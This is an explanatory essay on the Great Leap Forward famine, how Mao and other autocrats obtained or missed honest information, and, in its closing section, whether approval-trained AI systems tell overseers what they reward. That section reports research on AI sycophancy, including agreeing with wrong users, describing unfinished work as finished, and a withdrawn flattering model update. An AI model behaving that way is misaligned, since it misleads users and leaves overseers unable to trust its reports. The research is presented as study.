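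Those who remained had less reason to work hard because the new People's Communes pooled the harvest. Communal dining halls offered free meals, which encouraged people to eat and waste more while the food lasted. Local officials also promoted new farming methods that reduced yields. The chapter on the Great Leap Forward mentioned above cites research by Shuo Chen and Xiaohuan Lan, who trace part of the disaster to the earlier collectivisation of 1955–1957.

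False reports also caused some of the fall in output. In 1958 Mao and other senior leaders thought they had so much surplus grain that they worried about what to do with it. Mao proposed sowing less land to preserve its fertility, and officials quickly carried out the plan. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, a cut of about 9%. An, Li and Yang argue in *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward* that excessive procurement reduced later harvests too, because it left peasants without enough food to work productively.

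Official Chinese texts give a different mix of causes, which ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever* lists as excessive targets, arbitrary orders, boastfulness, natural disasters and the withdrawal of Soviet aid. Bad weather probably did some harm, but it cannot explain why the state took more grain as harvests shrank.

Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared argue that the famine could have happened even if officials had not lied, because the procurement system was too rigid. Planners set quotas in advance and could not adjust them when the harvest was poor, so the state took too much grain from the places that normally produced the most. This fits the otherwise puzzling fact that death rates were higher in areas that produced more grain per person. Fan and colleagues reply that the system had adjusted before. When floods struck Hubei in 1954, the state cut procurement there from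 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million. They think it failed to adjust in 1959 because China's leadership in Beijing did not know how bad the harvest was.

He and Wu cite an estimate by Hiroyuki Kasahara and Bingjing Li that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 27% lower under the procurement policy of 1957. False reports may account for less than that, because procurement policy also changed for other reasons, including the demands of industry. They may also account for more, because the estimate covers only the grain the state took and leaves out the grain farmers didn't plant.

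## Did Mao know about the famine?

Mao knew in 1958 and early 1959 that people were starving in parts of China. He probably did not know how many were dying in early 1960, when the famine was at its worst. Much of this ignorance was his own fault, because he had purged people who criticised his policies. Historians disagree about how much he knew and whether he would have acted differently if he had known more.

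### What the grain shipments reveal

No document records what Mao believed at each stage of the famine, so Fan and colleagues looked at what officials did with grain, a method they call "revealed knowledge". China's central leaders decided how much grain each province had to send elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages that were short of food. They could also draw on local granaries without telling Beijing, as Li Xiannian, a vice-premier at the time, later confirmed. If central leaders knew where people were starving, they should have taken less grain from those provinces, and provincial officials who knew should have sold more back.

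Fan and colleagues used provincial figures from 1954 to 1966 and four measures of how badly each province suffered. One was the fall in its grain output, and the others came from official death rates, a census and a survey of mothers. The table uses the first measure and shows how much the grain flows changed for every 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–1957 average.

| Year | Grain sent out of the province | Grain resold to its villages |
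|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 28 tonnes less | 22 tonnes more |
| 1956 | 29 tonnes less | 26 tonnes more |
| 1958 | No clear change | 13 tonnes more |
| 1959 | No clear change | 15 tonnes more |
| 1960 | No clear change | 11 tonnes more |
| 1961 | 12 tonnes less | 5 tonnes more |

After floods in 1954 and 1956, the Center took much less grain from provinces with poor harvests. It did not do so in 1959 or 1960, although provincial officials were already reselling more grain to their villages. On the other three measures, the provinces that suffered most in 1959 sent out more grain. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine by 1959 but the Center was largely unaware until the end of 1960.

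The test cannot distinguish what Mao knew from what his ministers knew, which may have differed. On at least two of the measures, provinces that were doing worse also sent out more grain in 1957, before the Great Leap Forward, so part of the 1959 pattern was not specific to the famine. The test also relies on inaction as evidence of ignorance, which is valid only if leaders who knew about the famine would have acted.

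China also exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. At the subsistence ration of 165 kilograms, this would have fed about 25 million people for a year. The exports don't prove that Mao was ignorant of the famine, because a leader who knew about it might still have sold grain abroad to pay for machinery. The decision to sow less grain in 1959 is stronger evidence of ignorance. A ruler who knew that grain was running short and wanted it for cities and exports had no reason to plant less of it. But Mao proposed the cut in 1958, so it doesn't show what he believed in the spring of 1960.

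### The harvest of 1958

Mao and his colleagues knew that local officials were exaggerating. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao an estimate of the year's grain harvest that explicitly allowed for inflated reports. Tan expected 425 million tonnes, and guaranteed 375 million even in the worst case. Officials later recalculated the harvest at about 200 million.

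Tan discounted the reports far too little, and even his worst case was 88% too high. This discount may itself have done harm, because a leader who has already reduced an inflated figure is likely to think the result is cautious. Fan and colleagues suggest that wishful thinking kept Mao and other leaders from correcting further. The leaders thought output was growing, only more slowly than officials claimed, when in 1959 it was falling.

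### Warnings that reached Beijing

The historian Zhou Xun has found documents that make it hard to describe Mao as simply ignorant of the famine. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou 2016) describes a report of 25 April 1958 in which the Party's central office recorded severe food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions.

Another document concerns Luliang county in Yunnan, where officials made villagers work more than ten hours a day on irrigation projects with very little food. By mid-August 1958 nearly 24,000 people had died in and around the county. The provincial leadership eventually reported this to Beijing and blamed corrupt local officials. Mao replied that the report was good and that Yunnan had learned its lesson. Xie Fuzhi, the provincial secretary who had launched the projects, soon became minister of public security.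 Zhou concludes that leaders in Beijing knew the extent of the starvation and carried on because they thought deaths were necessary.

The political scientist Thomas Bernstein gives Mao more credit for 1958 but blames him heavily for what followed. In *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), he writes that in late autumn 1958 Mao strongly condemned officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without giving them enough food or rest. Mao also recognised that the pressure of anti-rightist campaigns was a major cause of these abuses. He demanded that officials correct them, but would not accept that this required abandoning the Great Leap Forward.

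Mao received a much larger warning the following spring. In *Misjudgment and Persistence*, Wang (2022) reports that on 17 April 1959 Mao told the premier, Zhou Enlai, to send the leaders of 15 provinces a document about 25.17 million people who had nothing to eat. Wang thinks Mao must have understood the real situation by then. China's grain exports that year could have fed about as many people as the document mentioned.

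Bernstein calls Mao's later conduct "wilfulness". In July 1959 Mao revived the policies he had condemned the previous autumn and began a new, extremely harsh campaign against rightists. He had already seen what these policies did to peasants, so he should have expected the same result or worse, even if no province reported accurately. This argument is compatible with the findings of Fan and colleagues, because Mao could have been unaware of how many people were dying in early 1960 and still have been reckless in reviving policies that had starved people before.

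### "Half of the people"

The historian Frank Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (2010) that Mao received many reports from the countryside and "knew about the horror", but pushed for even more grain. His most striking evidence is the minutes of a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, where Mao told the Party to take up to a third of the grain and said it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, calls these words irrefutable proof that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it.

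Mao made this remark about a year before the worst months of the famine, so it cannot show what he knew during them. Dikötter's article describes only one report that probably reached Mao, an account of torture dated 30 November 1960. By then, Mao had already learned of the famine from other sources.

Bernstein (2013), reviewing Zhou Xun's document collection *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, reads Mao's remark at the Shanghai meeting as hyperbole. Mao had talked just as casually about losing half the population in a nuclear war. In October 1958 he had shown real concern that 40,000 people had starved in Yunnan, and soon after the Shanghai meeting he was worrying about the 25 million without food. The context is also ambiguous. Dikötter's article leaves out the preceding sentence, in which Mao said that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap Forward. He may have been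 using starvation as a crude comparison to argue for concentrating resources.

Even if Mao was exaggerating, his words could be dangerous. He made the remark while interrupting a report on grain procurement, and at the same meeting he urged officials to strike first and said peasants would not rebel if the state took no more than a third of the crop. In the next collection season the state took 39.7%, before subtracting grain it resold to villages. Soon after the meeting, a poster in Shandong claimed that Mao had ordered half the population to starve. Bernstein thinks such words may have encouraged subordinates to collect grain even when people would die as a result.

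In *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), a review of Dikötter's book, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda disputes Dikötter's reading of the evidence. He finds it plausible from the book's own narrative that the leadership took a long time to grasp the scale of the disaster. Mao's doctor, whom Dikötter treats as a reliable witness, doubted that Mao really knew. Ó Gráda accuses Mao of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions of people.

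### The Lushan meeting

In July 1959 the Party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi. They had already begun to retreat from some of the Great Leap Forward's policies, and most wanted to retreat further, according to an essay in the London Review of Books. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticising his radical policies and the false harvest reports. The letter did not mention famine. Mao took it as a challenge to his leadership and denounced Peng and his allies as an "anti-party clique". Other leaders who were on record as sharing Peng's doubts, including Zhou Enlai and Liu Shaoqi, the Party's second most senior man, then sided with Mao.

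The purge continued down to the villages. According to a 1961 figure cited by Bernstein, the Party had labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959–1960, 70% of them wrongly. After Lushan, an official could hardly report a famine without seeming to say that Peng had been right. Mao sometimes praised people for speaking frankly, but only when his leadership was not at stake. The famine put it at stake because his policies had helped cause it.

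Officials also stopped other people from telling Mao. In Xinyang, the prefecture in Henan where about a million people died, the local Party had the post office hold back more than 12,000 letters asking for help. A county secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 more. In one of these, a propaganda official wrote to Mao about exaggerated harvests and mass starvation. The county's leaders publicly humiliated the official and sent him to do hard labour.

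A few warnings did reach Beijing. In 1959 some local officials said they were short of grain, and Fan and colleagues report that the central government expressed concern but asked them to find their own solutions. That left the officials with little to gain from repeating the warning, and several months later they reported that they had the problem under control, although the famine had grown worse.

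When collectors missed their targets after the 1958 harvest, Mao blamed peasants for hiding grain and under-reporting their output. A ruler who believes this will not change his mind whether granaries are full or empty, because he can treat full ones as evidence of success and empty ones as evidence of hoarding.

Mao was more willing to believe good news. Wang writes that at the end of August 1959, Mao had a cheerful report on food supplies in Guizhou circulated across the country and mocked his critics for making a fuss about trifles. The province's security department later counted more than 2.5 million deaths from starvation between 1959 and 1961, or 14.7% of the population.

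Mao suspected that people were misleading him. The essay in the London Review of Books quotes him asking, "Why won't they tell me the truth?" His propaganda chief answered by describing an altar in Beijing's Temple of Heaven, where a man who calls out from the middle hears only his own voice echoing from every side.

### Quotas fixed in advance

A third explanation depends much less on what Mao knew. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that after procurement, the 1959 harvest left villages with an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. This is almost three times the 804 calories they think a population of that age structure needed to avoid mass deaths, and more than the 1,871 needed for heavy work and healthy children. An overall shortage of food in the countryside therefore cannot explain the famine. Some villages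 must have had far less food than others.

Meng and colleagues attribute this inequality to the rigid quotas, combined with the state's practice of taking a larger share of the expected harvest from more productive regions.

Suppose one province normally grows 400 kilograms of grain per person and another grows 250. Planners want each to keep 220, so they set quotas of 180 and 30. Then both harvests fall by 15%, as China's did in 1959, but the quotas stay the same.

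| | Productive province | Poorer province |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest per person | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota per person | 180 kg | 30 kg |
| Actual harvest per person | 340 kg | 213 kg |
| Grain left per person | 160 kg | 183 kg |

If the provinces have equal populations, the average person still has about 171 kilograms of grain, above the subsistence level of 165. But people in the productive province have fallen below that level, even though they grew far more grain and nobody has lied. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the deaths.

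Meng and colleagues' calculation may overstate how much food villages had. In the counties that He and Wu studied, people kept less than 165 kilograms a year on average, or about 1,620 calories a day by the same conversion. Meng and colleagues' sample of 19 provinces also leaves out Sichuan, one of the worst-affected provinces.

Fan and colleagues blame the Center's ignorance instead, because the system had adjusted to poor harvests before. After the flood of 1954, the state cut Hubei's procurement and sent the province 450,000 tonnes of grain. After a flood in 1956, it cut procurement in Hebei from 1.65 million tonnes to 1.25 million. Between 1954 and 1962, provinces whose harvests fell generally had to deliver less, except in 1959 and 1960.

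This is a good reply, and rigid quotas also cannot explain why the government sowed less grain. But the two accounts overlap. Meng and colleagues attribute the inflexibility partly to a weak administration and political tensions, which made it hard for officials to communicate. In both accounts, Beijing took too much grain because it relied on the wrong harvest figure. They differ over whether officials had inflated the figure or the planners' information was merely out of date.

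Meng and colleagues also date the government's first systematic response earlier, to the summer of 1960, when it began sending recently arrived workers back to their villages and cut food rations in the cities. If this was a response to the famine, the central government learned of it several months earlier than Fan and colleagues' test suggests, although many of the deaths had already occurred.

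### Would a better-informed Mao have sent relief?

Fan and colleagues give several reasons to think Mao would have sent relief if he had known about the famine. Peasants were the Party's main supporters, and Mao knew that famines had helped bring down Chinese dynasties. The state had 16.5 million tonnes of grain in its granaries in 1960 that it could have given out, and it had helped flood victims in 1954 and 1956.

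The floods are a poor comparison because nobody had to admit a mistake to help flood victims. Large-scale relief in the autumn of 1959 would have meant admitting that the Great Leap Forward was failing, a few months after Mao purged Peng for criticising it.

The provinces offer a better test of whether knowing about the famine led to relief, since Fan and colleagues' results suggest that provincial leaders knew. In 1959 those leaders resold an extra 15 tonnes to villages for every 100 tonnes of lost harvest, compared with 22 tonnes in 1954 and 26 in 1956, when Beijing still controlled resales. They had less grain to spare in 1959, and Beijing might have punished them if it had found out about the resales. Still, they provided only limited relief even though they apparently knew about the famine.

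Some provincial leaders kept collecting grain from people they knew were hungry. Wang reports that on 8 November 1960 the leaders of Hebei told local officials to collect at least 2.38 million tonnes and to try for more. The next month they told Beijing that since January the province had recorded more than 580,000 cases of oedema, a swelling that severe hunger can cause.

The Center's response after it learned of the famine was mixed. From June 1960 to October 1961, it repeatedly issued emergency orders to send grain to Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and the industrial province of Liaoning. In August 1961, when the Party's leaders all knew how severe the famine had been, Zhou Enlai told them, "we must tighten the countryside to protect the cities". But Zhou had also ordered relief grain for Sichuan, Anhui and Hunan in late 1960, and China's grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8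 million in 1961.

The imports seem to support Fan and colleagues, since leaders who knew about the famine bought grain abroad instead of selling it. But in July 1960 the Food Ministry reported that Beijing had enough grain for four days and Shanghai for two, so the danger to the cities may have influenced the leadership more than the deaths in the villages did. A better-informed Mao would probably have sent some relief in 1959, but there is little reason to think he would have put starving villagers first.

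### The discovery

In the spring of 1960 Mao again expressed concern about abnormal deaths, but according to *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* he did not apply the pressure needed to stop them. He was still optimistic in March, writing that good people and good deeds made up more than nine-tenths of the national picture.

On 24 October 1960 Mao received a report on the deaths in Xinyang, and it visibly shook him. He blamed class enemies who had supposedly taken over the local leadership. Within a month, investigators were travelling to the provinces to find out how many people had died. Yet in mid-November he still maintained that two-thirds of the country was in excellent condition.

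Mao no longer relied entirely on official reports. He asked senior colleagues to visit different regions, and told his bodyguards to go back to their home villages and describe what they saw. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that he doubted whether his colleagues were telling him the truth. Liu Shaoqi spent about two months in his native Hunan in early 1961, and what he saw turned him from a supporter of the Great Leap Forward into a fierce critic. Ó Gráda argues that a man of Liu's rank had to visit his own village to discover the scale of the famine because China had no secret police as well informed as the Soviet Union's, and its leaders depended on regional officials whom they hardly monitored.

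## How do autocrats try to get honest information?

Autocrats try to get honest information from sources other than the officials who report to them. They let newspapers expose local corruption, invite the public to complain, have secret police watch officials, and check statistics. Some now analyse what people write online. Rulers learn things this way, but officials usually run these channels and can withhold information that would hurt them. People who fear the ruler also say less wherever he might be listening.

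### Partly free media

A newspaper that exposes a corrupt county secretary helps the ruler, because the reporter's career does not depend on the secretary. But readers also learn of the corruption, and they know other people have read the same story. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2007) models a ruler who must weigh how free media keep his officials in check against how they may help citizens act together against him. He is less likely to allow free media if his country is rich in natural resources, because he then has less interest in making his officials perform well.

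Suppose a free press improves officials' work enough to bring the ruler an extra 10 in taxes, but raises his chance of losing office by 5 percentage points. If office is worth 100 to him, the added risk means an expected loss of 5, so he allows the press. If oil makes office worth 400, the expected loss is 20, so he censors it.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin report that data from many countries fit this prediction, both at a single point and over time. A later version of their paper, published in 2009 as *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, found that the media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries. This does not prove that rulers tolerate a freer press to watch their officials, because oil money may simply make it easier for a government to buy newspapers.

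A ruler can also choose which bad news to allow. In *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), Peter Lorentzen argues that China's central government gains from letting journalists investigate lower officials, but that too many of these stories could convince readers that discontent is widespread. In his model, the government allows less of this reporting when social tensions are high. If that is right, the ruler learns least about his officials from the press when their misconduct is most likely to cause unrest.

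Chinese censors similarly tend to leave up criticism of officials and policies, which can help Beijing manage local leaders, and to remove posts that might prompt street protests. A ruler can still learn from deleted posts, because his censors have to read them first, but not from people who write nothing because they expect deletion or worse.

### Complaints from the public

Citizens have little reason to protect a corrupt official, so their complaints should be more honest than reports from his colleagues. China takes complaints in person, by telephone and online, and governments as different as Egypt's, Russia's and Singapore's have opened complaint websites. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) studies what happens to such complaints after Chinese officials receive them.

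The Communist Party's propaganda departments collect online complaints at each level of government and pass them to the level above. But in a prefecture, the level between a county and a province, the local leaders decide whether the head of the propaganda department gets promoted, and the complaints may accuse those same leaders.

In December 2014 someone leaked the emails of one such department, in south central China. Pan and Chen found 643 reports on online opinion among them. Staff had sent some reports to the province and kept others within the prefecture, so the archive shows which complaints the department noticed and which it passed on. Pan and Chen focused on January to November 2014, when the archive is fullest. The department recorded 1,412 complaints in those months, not counting exact duplicates.

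| Subject of the complaint | Recorded | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to its leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those not about wrongdoing | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

A county counts as having ties if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top leaders came from there or had worked there. Counties without ties accounted for about 34% of all recorded complaints about wrongdoing, but about 44% of those the province received. So the province would have thought that misconduct was more concentrated in counties without ties than the full set of complaints suggested.

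The department told the province about a county police chief accused of torturing suspects. It did not pass on a complaint that about ten municipal enforcement officers in another county had severely beaten citizens for amusement outside a provincial conference on petitions and social stability.

Pan and Chen considered more innocent explanations. The department might have left out complaints that were trivial or second-hand, that the prefecture could handle itself, or that the province would hear about anyway. After they allowed for these, complaints about the prefecture's own wrongdoing were still 21 percentage points less likely than other complaints to be reported to the province. Among complaints about county wrongdoing, those about counties with ties were 11 points less likely to be reported, though the evidence for this gap is weaker (statistically significant only at the 10% level).

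The department also sent up complaints about problems affecting individuals much more often than those about problems affecting groups, and mildly worded complaints more often than angry ones. One would expect the reverse if staff were choosing the most serious problems.

The province could have found many of the missing complaints itself. About 84% of all complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, and most were still publicly visible when Pan and Chen looked. They cite an estimate that finding three years of strikes in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, would take one full-time employee about a year (2,080 hours). Pan and Chen conclude that provincial officials were not spending the time or money to look.

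The department mostly left complaints out and rarely had to invent anything. Omission is safer for staff than invention, because they can show an inspector a long series of true reports. Omissions are also harder for a superior to correct than an inflated harvest figure, which he can scale down.

These results come from one department's email, and provincial leaders may have learned more by telephone or from other agencies. The incentives seem common, though, since local and provincial leaders were at the same career stages in 45 of the 54 other prefectures that Pan and Chen sampled as in this one. The accused officials also seem to have suffered little. By December 2016, Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had implicated none of the prefecture's leaders, and its party secretary had been promoted.

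Complaints can still have some effect. Pan and Chen cite research finding that Weibo posts naming an official and mentioning corruption predict later corruption charges by the central government. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu 2016) reports a field experiment covering 2,103 Chinese counties, in which about a third of county governments answered citizens' online requests. County governments were more likely to answer if the writer threatened to complain to their superiors. They would have little reason to care about this threat if complaints never reached those superiors.

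Rulers also use complaints to judge the public mood. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, whose work Pan and Chen cite, studied how leaders in communist Bulgaria used them as a "barometer of public opinion". He treats a complaint as a sign of some remaining trust, because people rarely write to an office they expect to ignore them. A drop in complaints can therefore mean that people have lost that trust. It may also mean that a lower department has stopped passing complaints on. A ruler who sees only the total could mistake either problem for contentment.

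### Secret police and rival agencies

A ruler who does not want citizens to read about his officials' misconduct can have secret police investigate it instead. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin treat this as the main alternative to free media. But the police may collude with the officials they are watching, and preventing this is expensive.

Suppose an official would pay up to 100 to hide a theft. If only one agency knows about it, the ruler has to offer more than 100 for the information. With two agencies, he can offer 60 to whichever reports first. The official would then have to pay each agency at least 60 to keep quiet, or 120 in total, more than he is willing to pay. Competition cuts the ruler's costs only while the agencies act separately. If their chiefs agree to keep quiet together, they can split a bribe of 80, and 40 each is better than an even chance of winning 60. The ruler therefore has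 to keep the chiefs from trusting each other.

Agency chiefs who distrust each other may lie for other reasons. An agency that earns its budget by uncovering plots has a reason to invent them, and its rival has a reason to dismiss even the real ones. A ruler who receives contradictory reports may choose the one closer to his own opinion. Both agencies will then do best by reporting what they think he believes, as the workers in Prendergast's model do.

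Pan and Chen write that secret police and oversight committees generally fail to give rulers reliable information about officials because, as with the propaganda department, the monitors gain by cooperating with the people they monitor. However, much of the argument about rival agencies is theoretical. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin use cross-country data on oil and press freedom, which do not measure how often secret police collude.

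### Official statistics

Statistics can reveal a problem that no official wants to mention, if statisticians are free to publish them. The Soviet government disliked the results of its 1937 census and executed the civil servants in charge. The Becker Friedman Institute, in its summary of Martinez's research, gives this as an extreme example of what can happen without checks and balances. Later statisticians knew they could be killed for reporting unwelcome figures.

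In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) looked for exaggeration in GDP figures, which measure the total value of what a country produces, by comparing them with the light that satellites recorded at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. This light generally increases as an economy grows and is very hard for a government to fake.

Suppose a 10% increase in light accompanies a 3% rise in reported GDP in democracies and a 4% rise in autocracies. If light tracks real economic activity equally well in both, the autocracies are overstating their growth by a third. Martinez's actual estimate is about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grows by 2% typically reports 2.7%. Over 21 years, an economy that grew by 52% would appear to have grown by 75%.

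The method assumes that night-time light tracks economic activity equally well in autocracies and democracies. An autocracy could look dishonest only because its growth came from industries that emit little light. Martinez found that differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints, which supports his interpretation.

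In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), Martinez said that autocracies do not inflate figures that outsiders can check, such as international trade. They mainly exaggerate public investment and government consumption. Only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies were democracies by official figures, but ten were after he adjusted the data.

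This evidence does not establish who was deceived. A ruler may have accurate figures and publish inflated ones as propaganda, or may publish in good faith figures that provincial officials have inflated. Both would produce the same gap between reported growth and light. Governments that do not inflate trade figures seem to know what foreigners can check, which suggests some deliberate deception of outsiders, but local officials could also be inflating the investment figures they send to the capital.

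At least some Chinese leaders knew that official statistics were unreliable. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary, said in 2007 that GDP figures were "for reference only". He relied on other measures, such as electricity use, which helped because they were by-products of real activity and officials' careers presumably depended less on them. If a ruler started promoting officials for electricity use, they would have a reason to waste electricity.

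China has also changed who controls its statisticians. During the Great Leap Forward, the statistics bureau depended on local leaders. According to Pan and Chen, it is now one of the few agencies whose local offices answer mainly to higher offices in the same agency. This should make it harder for local leaders to dictate figures, although the political scientist Jeremy Wallace has still found misreporting by Chinese provinces.

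### Digital surveillance and AI

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could help dictatorships overtake democracies. Dictatorships' desire to concentrate all information in one place was a handicap in the 20th century, because no ministry could process so much of it. He suggested that machine learning might turn this desire into an advantage.

*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs article by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, questions whether machine learning can give autocrats honest information. Farrell (2023) summarises the argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Officials falsify the data that affect their careers, and a system that learns from false data will produce false results. Such systems can also reinforce their own mistakes. For instance, if police search a district because a model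 predicts dissent there, they will find more dissent than in places they do not search, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. Autocracies have fewer ways to correct these mistakes than democracies, where critics can point them out publicly. Farrell describes these arguments as "plausibility claims".

The political scientist Eddie Yang independently made a similar argument and tested it. He argues that repression leads people to censor themselves, so their data contain less useful information, and AI trained on those data performs worse. Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

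Suppose 40% of people oppose a policy and 60% support it. Because of fear, only 5% of the opponents post about it online, compared with 20% of the supporters. Opponents then write one post in seven, so a model that classified every post correctly would estimate opposition at 14%. Collecting ten times as many posts would give the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error. If the police become harsher and only 1% of opponents post, estimated opposition falls to 3%, although nobody has changed their mind.

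Yang used 10 million Weibo posts to test a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. According to Farrell, adding more censored data barely improved it, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, improved it significantly. An autocracy may therefore depend on freer countries for the speech it has suppressed at home. According to the Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page, a 2023 article argues that this gives autocracies an advantage, because they can collect good data from democracies, while democracies take in data distorted by repression.

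*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) cites studies in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. It also notes that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. This is compatible with Yang's result, since foreign data could help a good deal without solving the problem. Law adds that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

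Law also describes how automated censorship can hide ridicule from its targets. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Someone in China then tried to send a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality on the messaging service WeChat, but it never arrived. Xi may not know that people are making such jokes unless someone reports them to him. Users who notice the censorship will also make fewer of them.

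Yang tested a tool for censors, not whether a ruler can use AI to learn what the public thinks. Self-censorship should weaken both uses, but by different amounts, because a censor only needs to recognise dangerous posts when they appear, while a ruler also wants to know about opinions that nobody has posted. The test also predates current language models, which are probably much better at interpreting coded phrases. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough. That seems right about opinions people keep entirely to themselves, but less certain about those they express indirectly. Law's essay repeats the general argument without testing newer models.

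AI is more promising for checking physical facts. A county secretary who reports a record harvest cannot change a satellite image of his fields. A ruler with such images in 1958 would have had good reason to doubt the inflated harvest reports known as "grain satellites". Harari's argument is strongest here, because the data do not depend on anyone's willingness to speak. But someone still has to examine the images and tell the ruler what they mean. The province in Pan and Chen's study could have read most of the missing complaints online, but it kept relying on the prefecture's summaries.

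### Who else hears the bad news

A ruler can keep bad news from his opponents by collecting it in secret, but he then relies on the officials who collect it. Farrell mentions opinion polls that authoritarian governments run quietly and show only to officials. The public doesn't learn from them how many people are unhappy, but nobody outside the government can tell if an official changes the results. People who suspect that the government is asking may also not answer honestly.

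Officials find it harder to tamper with a public source of information, but the ruler's opponents can use it too. If he loses a semicompetitive election, everyone learns that he is unpopular, and hungry people who read about a failed harvest in a newspaper may learn that they are not alone. The ruler is more likely to accept this risk when the news concerns a county secretary he can dismiss than when it concerns one of his own policies.

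An autocrat can sometimes avoid both dangers by asking people who have no office to protect, as Mao did when he sent his bodyguards home to their villages. But such people can describe only what they happen to see, and his closest advisers have a reason to interfere with any outside source that might contradict them. Putkaradze gives the example of Potemkin villages, the sham settlements that a minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great when she left her palace to see the country for herself.

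## Do AI systems trained on approval report what their overseers reward?

AI systems trained on human approval often report what their overseers reward. They tend to agree with people who are wrong, and many describe unfinished work as finished. But approval training is only one likely cause. In the few models whose training researchers can follow stage by stage, much of this flattery appears before approval training begins.

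### How approval training works

A chatbot begins as a model that predicts the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it to imitate example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Next they train it on approval, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People read a question with two possible answers and choose the one they prefer.
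2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it answered before.

Only differences between scores matter. In the most widely used version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

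Here *r* is the reward, or score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time.

If the third step works perfectly, the adjusted chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to:

old probability × exp(reward / *β*)

*β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting. A smaller *β* lets the chatbot move further towards whatever scores well.

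As an illustration, suppose a model gives flattering answers 20% of the time, and raters score them one point higher than honest ones.

| *β* | Weight on a flattering answer | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 93% |

At a *β* of 0.5, flattering answers have a weight of 1.48 (0.2 × 7.4) and honest ones 0.8, so the flattering share is 1.48/2.28, or 65%. Training can also exaggerate the raters' preference. They would choose flattery in 73% of comparisons, but at a *β* of 0.25 the model flatters 93% of the time. Even if they chose it only 55% of the time, the flattering share would rise from 20% to 36% at the same *β*.

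### What raters reward

Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system agrees with or flatters a person at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in several commercial chatbots. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that they also found raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Wen and colleagues (2024) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model better at convincing its evaluators without making it correspondingly more correct.

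The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. Users had complained that it endorsed obviously incorrect claims and reinforced worrying beliefs, according to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026). OpenAI attributed the behavior to training that gave too much weight to short-term signs of approval, according to Shapira and colleagues.

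Raters' choices may also be weaker evidence of quality than developers assume. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. The participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. This suggests that many preferences are weak enough for something superficial to decide them. It does not show that developers' data are wrong, because developers do not swap answers.

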